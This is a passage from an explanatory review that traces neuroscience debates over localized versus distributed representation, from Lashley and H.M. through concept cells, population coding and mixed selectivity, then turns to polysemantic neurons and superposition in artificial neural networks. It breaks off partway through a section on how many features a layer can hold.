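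Lashley's existing beliefs may be part of why he preferred to explain his results by the action of the whole cortex. Tizard argues that Lashley set out to show that the brain obeyed the principles of Gestalt psychology, whose founders held that a whole can determine the behaviour of its parts. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, finds that Lashley was well aware of this danger. In unpublished notes, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, he complained that psychologists' prior theories shaped which experiments they ran and what they counted as evidence. Liggieri thinks Lashley never fully escaped the problem himself.

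### Memory outside the areas Lashley removed

Lashley had looked for memories in the cortex, almost entirely in rats. The next major evidence came from a man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the outer cortex. H.M.'s seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events.

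The psychologist Brenda Milner tested H.M. in 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, although he was 29. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Scoville and Milner published his case in 1957 with nine others. The memory loss was worst in patients whose operations had reached far back into the hippocampus. One patient who had lost tissue on both sides, but only in front of the hippocampus, had no lasting memory problem.

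H.M.'s case is hard to reconcile with mass action as a general theory of memory. He had lost a small part of his brain and kept his intelligence, but his memory for new events was severely damaged. He could still recall much of his earlier life, so his memory loss does not show that his memories had been stored in the hippocampus. Milner also found that he got better over three days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember having done it before. The hippocampus is therefore needed to form some kinds of memory but not others. Later scans showed that the surgeon had also removed some of the neighbouring cortex, so H.M.'s case alone cannot show how much of the loss was due to the hippocampus.

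Damage to the hippocampus may also have caused some of the errors that Lashley attributed to lost cortex. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues showed that rats without a hippocampus have great trouble learning where a platform is hidden in a pool of cloudy water. The upper part of a rat's hippocampus lies directly beneath the cortex at the back of the brain, where a deep lesion can easily reach it. Lashley and Wiley checked for deeper damage and found that the correlations barely changed when they left out rats with significant damage below the cortex, but they kept rats with slight damage to the top of the hippocampus.

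The best case for a memory with a precise location came from a much simpler kind of learning. Richard Thompson and his colleagues played rabbits a tone and then blew a puff of air at one eye. After many repetitions, the rabbits closed that eye when they heard the tone, before the air arrived. In 1984 David McCormick and Thompson reported that a small lesion in the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum, abolished the learned blink. The rabbits still blinked at the puff, so they could close the eye. They could still learn to blink at the tone with the other eye, so they could hear it.

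That left open whether the memory formed in the nucleus or passed through it on the way to the muscles. In 1993 Krupa, Thompson and Thompson tested this by temporarily silencing parts of the pathway with a drug while training the rabbits. When they silenced the area around the nucleus, the rabbits did not blink at the tone, and after the drug wore off they had to learn from the beginning. When they silenced the red nucleus, a later stage of the pathway, the rabbits did not blink during training either, but as soon as the drug wore off they blinked at the tone as if they had been learning all along. So the learning happened before the signal reached the red nucleus, and it depended on the cerebellum.

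Researchers still disagree about how much of this memory is in the nucleus and how much is in the cerebellar cortex above it. Both are in the cerebellum, so Lashley would not have found the memory even if he had removed a rabbit's entire cerebral cortex.

If half a second of silence separates the tone from the puff, rabbits need the hippocampus as well as the cerebellum. How localized a memory looks therefore depends partly on what the animal has to learn, and a rat has to learn far more to run a maze than a rabbit does to blink at a tone.

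### Cell assemblies

Donald Hebb, a former student of Lashley's, had already suggested in 1949 how a memory could be widely distributed and still depend on particular cells. He began by proposing that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces earlier versions of the idea that learning changes the connections between cells, including one by the psychologist William McDougall. Lashley had rejected such theories in 1930, when there was no direct evidence that these connections had any role in learning.

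Hebb worked out what the rule would do to a large network. Suppose a rat often sees the same corner of a maze. Each time, the sight activates many of the same cells, scattered over several areas, and the connections between them grow stronger. Eventually, activity in some of these cells is enough to set off the rest, and the activity can keep circulating for a moment after the rat has turned away. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly.

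An assembly has no single location, and it can survive the loss of some cells because the others can still excite one another. Larger lesions remove more cells and do more harm, consistent with mass action. But the memory depends on particular connections between particular cells, so cells outside the assembly cannot simply take over. A cell can also belong to several assemblies, so one lesion can weaken many memories without destroying any of them. Lashley's maze results fit this proposal and Hunter's equally well.

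To test Hebb's idea more directly, researchers had to find the cells that were active during one experience and control them later. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and their colleagues at MIT did this in 2012. They used mice in which strongly active cells in part of the hippocampus would produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocked production of the protein. To tag cells during a frightening experience, the researchers withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber and then restored the drug. When they later shone light on the tagged cells in a different chamber, the mice froze, as frightened mice do. Mice whose tagged cells came from a chamber without shocks did not react this way.

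The next year the same group created a false memory. They tagged the cells that were active while mice were in a harmless chamber, then reactivated those cells with light while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless chamber. In 2014 Christine Denny and colleagues silenced tagged hippocampal cells, and the mice then showed much less fear of the place where they had received shocks.

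These experiments contradict Lashley's claim that memory is not a function of individual cells. But they do not show that the whole memory is in the hippocampus, because the tagged cells might work by activating cells elsewhere. Switching on all the tagged cells at once with a flash of light is also a crude imitation of ordinary remembering.

In 2022 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues looked for the cells of one such fear memory throughout the mouse brain. They examined 247 regions for cells that were active both when the mice learned to fear a chamber and when they returned to it, and judged that 117 of the regions were likely to hold part of the memory. Activity at both times doesn't prove that a cell stores the memory, since some of these cells may respond to fear or to the chamber itself, so the researchers also manipulated the tagged cells in some regions. Reactivating the cells in several regions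 together produced more freezing than reactivating those in one.

Lashley was therefore right that a memory of this kind is spread over much of the brain. Mass action also has a modern counterpart, since reactivating more of the memory's cells produces stronger recall. But the regions are not interchangeable, and only certain cells within each one belong to the memory. Hebb's theory left open how much each cell could represent by itself. Within a few years of his proposal, physiologists were recording from single cells in living animals' brains to find out.

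## Do single nerve cells stand for single things?

To study single cells, physiologists needed electrodes fine enough to pick up one cell's impulses. An older technique recorded slow waves of voltage from many cells at once. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel of Harvard pointed out that the older technique could not distinguish patches of cortex smaller than about a square millimetre. They pushed tungsten microelectrodes through the visual cortex of 40 anaesthetised cats, shone spots, bars and edges of light onto a screen, and looked for whatever made a cell fire.

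Cells on the way from the eye to the cortex have round receptive fields, in which a small spot of light in the centre has the opposite effect to light in the ring around it. Hubel and Wiesel found no such fields among the 303 cortical cells they described. They classed 233 as simple, meaning that each had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side in its part of the visual field. Light in the excitatory regions makes a simple cell fire more, light in the inhibitory regions makes it fire less, and light on both at once has little effect. The best stimulus is therefore a bar or an edge at one angle, and turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were complex. One of them did not respond to round spots but responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in its field.

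Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cell's inputs determine what it responds to. A simple cell could receive signals from several earlier cells whose round fields lie in a row, and a complex cell from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle. This scheme had no obvious last stage. If cells for edges could feed cells for corners, some later cell might respond only to hands, or only to one person's face.

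Three years earlier, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues had reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern of light in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that neither he nor Keffer Hartline believed much of this at first, though both had worked on the same cells. Engineers trying to make machines recognise patterns already had a name, feature extraction, for what the frog's cells seemed to be doing.

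### Barlow's doctrine and the grandmother cell

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, turned these findings into a general theory of perception, which he called a neuron doctrine. He put it forward as five "dogmas", and admitted that they were speculative:

1. To understand the nervous system, one has to look at how individual cells interact, and not at anything larger or smaller.
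2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience and development match each cell's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the world.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells out of a very large number, and each of them represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
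5. The faster such a cell fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The fourth claim went furthest beyond the evidence, because Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to edges and not to anything a word would normally describe. But Barlow did not think one cell was enough for a whole perception. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* compares Barlow's "cardinal" cells with the "pontifical" cell that William James discussed in the nineteenth century. A pontifical cell would sit alone at the top of the hierarchy. There would be many cardinal cells, and a scene would activate several of them, much as a sentence uses several words.

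The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Lettvin told in a lecture to MIT students in 1969, which Barwich (2019) describes in *The Value of Failure in Science*. In the joke, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that represent his mother. Afterwards the patient still understands what a mother is, but has no associations with his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had independently made a similar but serious proposal, using the name "gnostic units".

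Barwich argues that scientists never disproved the grandmother cell, because they never settled what it was. Some used the name for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother, and others for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general. It was also unclear whether such a cell should respond to her voice or the smell of her house. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such a cell existed, but admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer".

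Lettvin's joke contains a strict definition. The surgeon's operation works only if the cells he removes respond to the mother and nothing else, and no other cells can take their place. Recording can at least partly test the first condition, but testing the second requires removing or silencing the cells.

### The Jennifer Aniston recordings

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy for a week or so to find where their seizures begin. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients through fine wires at the tips of the electrodes. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. H.M. had lost much of this region. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects.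 They quickly checked which pictures had made a cell fire, then in a later session showed three to eight different pictures of each of the same people or things.

The researchers recorded 993 units. A unit is a signal that seems to come from one cell or from a few neighbouring cells that the software could not separate. About two thirds of the units were of the second kind. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on. Fifty-one units were invariant, meaning that they responded to different pictures of the same person or thing and to little else.

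The best-known unit was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired about five impulses at each of the seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and was almost silent otherwise. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A face and a written name share no visual pattern, so the response must have depended on who the patient took the picture to show. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple, and that patient thought both buildings were the opera house.

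Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. The researchers had also tried only a tiny fraction of the pictures a person might recognise, and finding an effective one so quickly suggested to them that each cell might respond to more than one thing. The human medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells. If exactly one of them represented each familiar thing, a rough calculation suggests that a session with 47 units and 94 pictures would produce a match about once in 200,000 sessions. The researchers found 51 invariant units in 21 sessions.

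The calculation rules out one cell per person, but many cells might still represent Aniston and nobody else. If a person can recognise 20,000 things and the region's cells are divided evenly among them, a set of 100 pictures would activate about one cell in 200, or five of the 993 units. The actual number was 132. The researchers had chosen pictures that had already made a cell fire, which biases the comparison in favour of shared cells, but the gap is large.

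### How many things does one cell respond to?

A cell that responds to only one picture in a hundred may still respond to many other things, because a hundred pictures are a small sample of what a person knows. Suppose a cell responds to 0.5% of the things a person knows, or 100 out of 20,000. If researchers show pictures of 88 things chosen at random, the cell has a 64% chance of responding to none, a 28% chance of responding to exactly one and a 7% chance of responding to more. So among such cells that respond at all, about four in five will seem to stand for a single thing, even though each responds to 100.

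Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), worked backwards from the recordings to estimate the true fraction, which they called *a*. For a single cell that responds to *r* of *S* pictures, if every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, the probability density of *a* is

*f*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) · C(*S*, *r*) · *a*^*r* · (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*)

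where C(*S*, *r*) is the number of ways of choosing *r* pictures out of *S*. The mean of this distribution is (*r* + 1)/(*S* + 2). One response to 100 pictures therefore gives an estimate of 2/102, or about 2%, which would be 400 things out of 20,000.

Looking at one responsive cell overestimates the share of things a typical cell responds to, because most cells in a session do not respond to anything. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the cells recorded in each session, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions. With a strict definition of a response, they estimated that a cell responds to 0.54% of things on average. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them, and each thing activates about 5 million cells. A later estimate by Quian Quiroga's group, as reported in Discover (2009), was lower, with each cell responding to a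 few dozen things and each picture activating about a million cells.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Researchers do not count the many cells near an electrode that never fire during a recording, and the patients saw faces and places they already knew well. Both facts probably make the estimates too high. But some of the counted units that did not respond may have had nothing to do with recognising things, and leaving out half of them raises the estimate to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also considered that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things a person is currently keeping track of, but a typical picture would still activate millions of cells.

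When a cell responds to more than one thing, those things are often related. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired at a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a 2013 paper that defends grandmother cells, describes a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Whether such a cell stands for one thing or several depends on what counts as a thing. If a cell stands for the cast of *Friends*, it still has a single meaning, though a broader one. Nobody has shown a patient enough pictures to determine how broad that meaning is.

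Researchers now usually speak of concept cells, a name that does not imply that each concept has only one cell. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses the term for units that respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and to the matching written name. Of 314 units that responded to a single picture, 86 also responded to the matching name. The paper notes that any unit that stayed silent might have qualified if its preferred concept had been among the pictures, so the count could easily be too low. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) concludes that a small assembly of cells represents each concept, close to what Hebb had proposed.

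The recordings do not show that people need these cells to recognise anyone. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledged that people who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still identify what is in a picture. They thought the cells help turn what a person sees into a lasting memory. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, likewise argue that cells in this region mostly leave out sensory detail, which other parts of the cortex supply. Concept cells may therefore be typical of the memory system and rare elsewhere. In one part of the monkey's visual cortex, for example, cells respond to roughly a third of the pictures shown.

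### Reading a movement from many cells

Cells that respond to a third of everything are of little use singly. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed how precise a large group of such cells can be. They trained monkeys to move a handle from a central point towards one of eight targets and recorded from cells in the motor cortex. Most cells fired during movements in many directions. Each had one direction for which it fired fastest, and its rate fell off smoothly on either side. If the arm moves in direction θ and cell *i* prefers θᵢ, the cell's firing rate is roughly

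*r*ᵢ = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θᵢ)

where *b* is its average rate and *k* is how strongly direction affects it. One cell cannot identify a movement, because it fires equally fast for directions 40 degrees to the left and 40 degrees to the right of its favourite. Georgopoulos and his colleagues therefore gave each cell an arrow that points in its preferred direction, **c**ᵢ, scaled the arrow by how far the cell's rate was above or below average, and added up all the arrows:

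**P** = Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *b*) **c**ᵢ

They called **P** the population vector, and it pointed close to the direction in which the monkey's arm moved.

Four idealised cells, which prefer right, up, left and down, are enough to show why. If *k* is 1 and the arm moves to the right at 30 degrees above the horizontal, the cells' rates differ from their averages by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The left cell's negative weight reverses its arrow, so it adds to the right cell's arrow, and the down cell's arrow adds to the up cell's in the same way. The total is 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, which is 30 degrees. If the "up" cell dies, the total is 1.73 to the right and 0.5 upwards, or about 16 degrees. The estimate gets worse but doesn't fail altogether. With hundreds of cells, the loss of one would hardly matter, whereas if a single grandmother cell stood for something, its loss would leave no cell to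 represent that thing.

The researchers calculate the sum, and its success does not show that the brain does the same or that the cells represent direction as such. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov argued that cells that simply control muscles would show much the same tuning. But the finding does show that a group of cells can carry precise information that no single cell in it carries.

Vision provides similar evidence. *Invariant visual object recognition* reviews recordings from the temporal cortex of monkeys, in which information about what the animal was seeing grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells, up to about 20. If the cells had been copies of one another, a second cell would have added almost no information. The human hippocampus, where the Aniston cell was found, also does not rely only on highly selective cells. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human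 Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 cells from 24 people remembering pictures from five categories, and found that many cells contributed to representing each category.

### The dispute over the face area

While physiologists were recording from cells, other researchers used brain scanners to return to the older question about regions. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned people with functional MRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In 12 of 15 people, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, which they named the fusiform face area, responded significantly more to faces than to common objects. They tested simpler explanations, for instance by comparing faces with scrambled faces, houses and hands, and the patch still responded more to faces.

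James Haxby and his colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2001. They showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses, chairs and shoes, and measured the pattern of activity across all the object-sensitive cortex in the lower temporal lobe. They then split each person's data in half. In about 96% of comparisons, the pattern for a category in one half was more like the pattern for the same category in the other half than like the pattern for a different category. When they left out all the voxels that responded most strongly to the category, the score fell only to about 94%. Activity within the face area also differed between categories other than faces. Haxby's group concluded that the representations of faces and objects overlap, and that both weak and strong responses carry information.

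Both sets of results have held up reasonably well. They are compatible because Kanwisher's group asked which stimulus an area responds to most, while Haxby's asked what an observer could work out from the whole pattern. An observer with a computer may find information that the brain never uses. Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher replied in 2002 that activity in the face area distinguished faces from other things well, but distinguished the other things from one another poorly.

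Stimulation gave more direct evidence that the area contributes to seeing faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues passed current through face-selective sites in a patient's fusiform cortex. The patient reported that the face of the person in front of him was changing shape, while other objects looked almost the same. This supports localizing face perception to the region, but it is little evidence about the cells inside it. Monkeys have several face areas of their own, and in 2006 Doris Tsao and her colleagues found that 97% of the visually responsive cells in one of these areas preferred faces.

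Those cells do not stand for individual faces. In 2017 Le Chang and Tsao described faces by 50 numbers, covering features such as hairline width and skin tone. A typical cell's firing rate rose steadily along one direction in this 50-dimensional space and stayed the same when a face changed in any direction perpendicular to it. From the activity of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could accurately reconstruct the face the monkey had seen. Here the region is specialised for faces, but each cell responds to one property of a face, and identifying a face requires the activity of many cells.

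### Mixed selectivity

Each of Chang and Tsao's cells had one direction that described it. But in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning and flexible behaviour, physiologists kept finding cells that seemed to have no consistent meaning. A cell might respond to one picture during one task and to a different picture during another. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and their colleagues argued that the brain needs such cells, which many researchers had treated as a nuisance.

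The reason comes from a small piece of algebra. Suppose that one cell signals whether *a* is present (1 if it is, 0 if not) and another does the same for *b*. A later cell has to fire when exactly one of the two is present. The later cell takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total is above some threshold *T*, so with weights *u* and *v* it needs:

- 0 < *T*, to stay silent when neither is present
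- *u* > *T*, to fire for *a* alone
- *v* > *T*, to fire for *b* alone
- *u* + *v* < *T*, to stay silent when both are present

The second and third conditions together require *u* + *v* to be more than 2*T*. Since *T* is positive, that contradicts the fourth, so no choice of weights will work. Adding a cell that responds to *a* + *b* does not help either, because it is itself only a weighted sum of the first two. But a cell that fires only when both are present, and so signals the product *ab*, solves the problem immediately. The required output is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*:

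| *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A physiologist who tested the *ab* cell with *a* alone would see no response, and one who tested it with *a* while *b* happened to be present would mistake it for an *a* cell. The *ab* cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means that its response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. It computes a product, which is easy to interpret, but other nonlinear mixtures are useful too. When a large group of cells combines the same inputs in many different ways, a later cell can pick out almost any combination by adjusting its weights.

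Rigotti and his colleagues analyzed recordings from 237 prefrontal cells in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in a row and then, depending on the task, either judged whether a later sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. After the researchers cancelled out each cell's average preference for one task over the other, they could still tell from the population's activity which task the monkey was doing. The activity patterns also varied in about as many independent ways as the 24 combinations of task and objects allowed. When the monkeys made mistakes, the patterns varied in fewer independent ways, and the reduction was in the nonlinear part of the responses.

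That last result shows only a correlation between mixed selectivity and performance. Mixed selectivity is also not universal. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found that cells in part of the rat's frontal cortex fell into distinct groups, each tuned to a single variable in the rat's decision. Where cells do respond to several things, it may instead be because the brain represents more features than it has cells. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) say in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that this typically leads to mixed selectivity.

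### Where the debate stands

Until recently, physiologists recorded from the areas they already thought were important, so they were likely to find functions where they expected them. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, tried to avoid this by placing electrodes on a grid across the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The laboratories recorded 621,733 units in 279 brain areas, and 75,708 of these units met strict standards for being single cells.

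How widespread the signals were depended heavily on what they represented. Only 0.5% of cells distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second, once the analysis had allowed for the mouse's choice. The earliest signals appeared in the textbook order, after about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus and 42 in the primary visual cortex, and reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. About 4% of cells reflected the mouse's coming choice, and many of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, where few people had looked for them. The researchers could read the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 areas they analysed most closely, and could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward.

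Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a few brain systems produce a behaviour like this one. That seems right for a model of which areas are active. But a mouse that gets a reward also licks, so some of the "reward" signal may come from the movement of its tongue. Earlier experimenters had also silenced areas with strong decision signals without much effect on the animals' decisions, so the areas that a mouse needs for the task could be far fewer than the areas that carry information about it. Recording capacity is still growing, and Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded through 3,072 channels at once and read the details of mice's licking from more than 20 regions. But recording through more channels does not show which areas the mouse needs.

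The best recent evidence for specialization in humans comes from language. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev describe a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds to both spoken and written language. It responds little or not at all when people do arithmetic, listen to music or read computer code. In 2022, Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues found the same network in speakers of 45 languages. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic, which also suggests that the two are separate. Within the network, though, Fedorenko's group has found that every part they have tested responds to both grammar and the meanings of words.

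Critics of localization think that brain scans make functions look more confined than they are, which is the main argument of Noble and colleagues' 2024 call for anti-localizationism. A typical scanning experiment has too few participants to detect weak effects, so only the strongest pass the statistical threshold and appear on the map, as isolated spots. In 2012, Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned three people 100 times each during a simple visual task and found activity linked to the task in more than 95% of the brain. Weak activity may not matter to the task, but we can't tell that from a map that leaves it out.

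A different objection is that a brain area may have no fixed function. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites an experiment in which people watched videos and looked for either vehicles or humans. Almost every region of the cortex changed what it responded to depending on the target. In another experiment, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days while they learned braille. By the end, magnetic stimulation showed that their visual cortex had become involved in reading by touch. The paper concludes that no description of what an area computes can hold for every task.

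The two sides have moved closer together. Researchers who defend specialized areas accept that a task usually needs several of them, that an area can represent things through patterns across many cells, and that a selective cell may respond to more than one thing. Critics accept that damage to the early visual areas causes predictable gaps in sight, that stimulating a region can have predictable effects on behaviour, and that cells and areas are not interchangeable. Many neuroscientists have also stopped treating the single cell as the natural unit of explanation and instead study the space of patterns that a population of cells can produce. David Barack and John Krakauer describe this change as a move from a "Sherringtonian" to a "Hopfieldian" view.

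Neuroscientists still disagree about whether a part of the brain does the same job from one task to the next. The language network seems to do so, at least in healthy adults, but the prefrontal cells that Rigotti and his colleagues studied do not. When a cell or area has a stable job, researchers can label it and use what they learn in one experiment to predict the results of the next. Otherwise, the label applies only to the conditions they have tested.

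## Why did interpretability turn from neurons to features?

Interpretability researchers had hoped that neurons in artificial networks would have stable functions of this kind. In InceptionV1, the image network that Olah's team studied, many did. In language models such neurons seemed rare, though some researchers disputed this in late 2026. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

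That neuron is polysemantic. A label listing all four things would not be much use. A researcher can't tell from the neuron's firing which of the four is present, and switching the neuron off disturbs the model's handling of all of them.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. If that is right, citations and Korean may have no hidden theme in common. The neuron would contribute to several features, and researchers should look for those features.

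### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which neurons respond to more than one feature for a reason other than superposition. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one on each neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron responds to both features. The two features still fit into two dimensions without overlapping, because their directions remain at right angles, and a later layer can read either one perfectly with a weighted sum.

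Chance can also lead a neuron to represent several features, even when the model has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, whose 2024 work Shi and colleagues review, found that a model's random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and that some common training methods then keep them there.

A polysemantic neuron can also help a model make better predictions. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to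 guess between two tokens, but its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They then stopped trying to design models with interpretable neurons and looked for a way to decompose ordinary models after training.

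Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Better evidence would be a layer with more features than dimensions from which we can still read each feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features and two neurons are enough to see how this could work. Let the features' directions be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

**w**₁ = (1, 0), **w**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **w**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

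The layer's activation vector **h** is the sum of the active features' directions. To read feature *i*, a later layer computes **w**ᵢ · **h**. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −1/2. This overlap causes error, which researchers call interference. The later layer then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | Readouts | After the ReLU |
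|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two active, the readout for each is half its true value. With all three active, the directions cancel out, and no readout method could distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

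*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours, using the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds of full green and blue.

Whether fitting in the third feature is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active at the same time. Two or more are active together about 0.7% of the time if each is independently active with probability 0.05, and half the time if that probability is 0.5.

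The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always assume that the third is absent. If *p* is the probability that a feature is active, the average squared error, added up over the three features, is *p* for this simpler code. For the superposed code it is

1.5*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³

Superposition reduces error only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. At *p* = 0.05, the superposed code's error is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the simpler code. At *p* = 0.5, the superposed code's error is 0.56, compared with 0.5, so the model would do better to drop the third feature.

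The superposed code's advantage also depends on the ReLU. Without one, every active feature causes errors in the other two readouts, even when it is active alone. The superposed code's error is then 1.5*p*(1 + *p*), which is higher than the simpler code's at any level of sparsity.

### The toy models of 2022

A person chose those three directions. To find out whether a network would arrive at something similar by itself, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. Each feature was zero most or some of the time, depending on the experiment, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

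**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and **b** is a list of constants. When these constants are slightly negative, the ReLU also removes small positive interference. Training reduced the squared difference between **x** and **x**′, and the researchers gave some features more weight than others.

One experiment used models with five dimensions to represent 20 features. The model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were nearly always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by assigning pairs of features to opposite directions.

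With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions often formed regular shapes, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. A feature in a triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension, and one in an opposite pair gets half. As sparsity or importance changed, a feature could switch abruptly between having its own dimension, sharing one and being absent from the network.

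Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon replicated the main results. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a quirk of their setup and found it almost "too elegant to be true".

Because the researchers had made up the features, they could check exactly which ones the network represented and show that ordinary training can produce superposition. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so the reason to expect superposition there was indirect. A language model stores information about a huge number of things, and most of them, such as a person with a minor public profile, come up less than once in a million tokens.

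### How many features fit?

Later theoretical work showed that a layer's capacity is limited mainly by *k*, the number of features active at the same time, since each of them adds some interference. The total number of features, *n*, limits it much less, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *m*.

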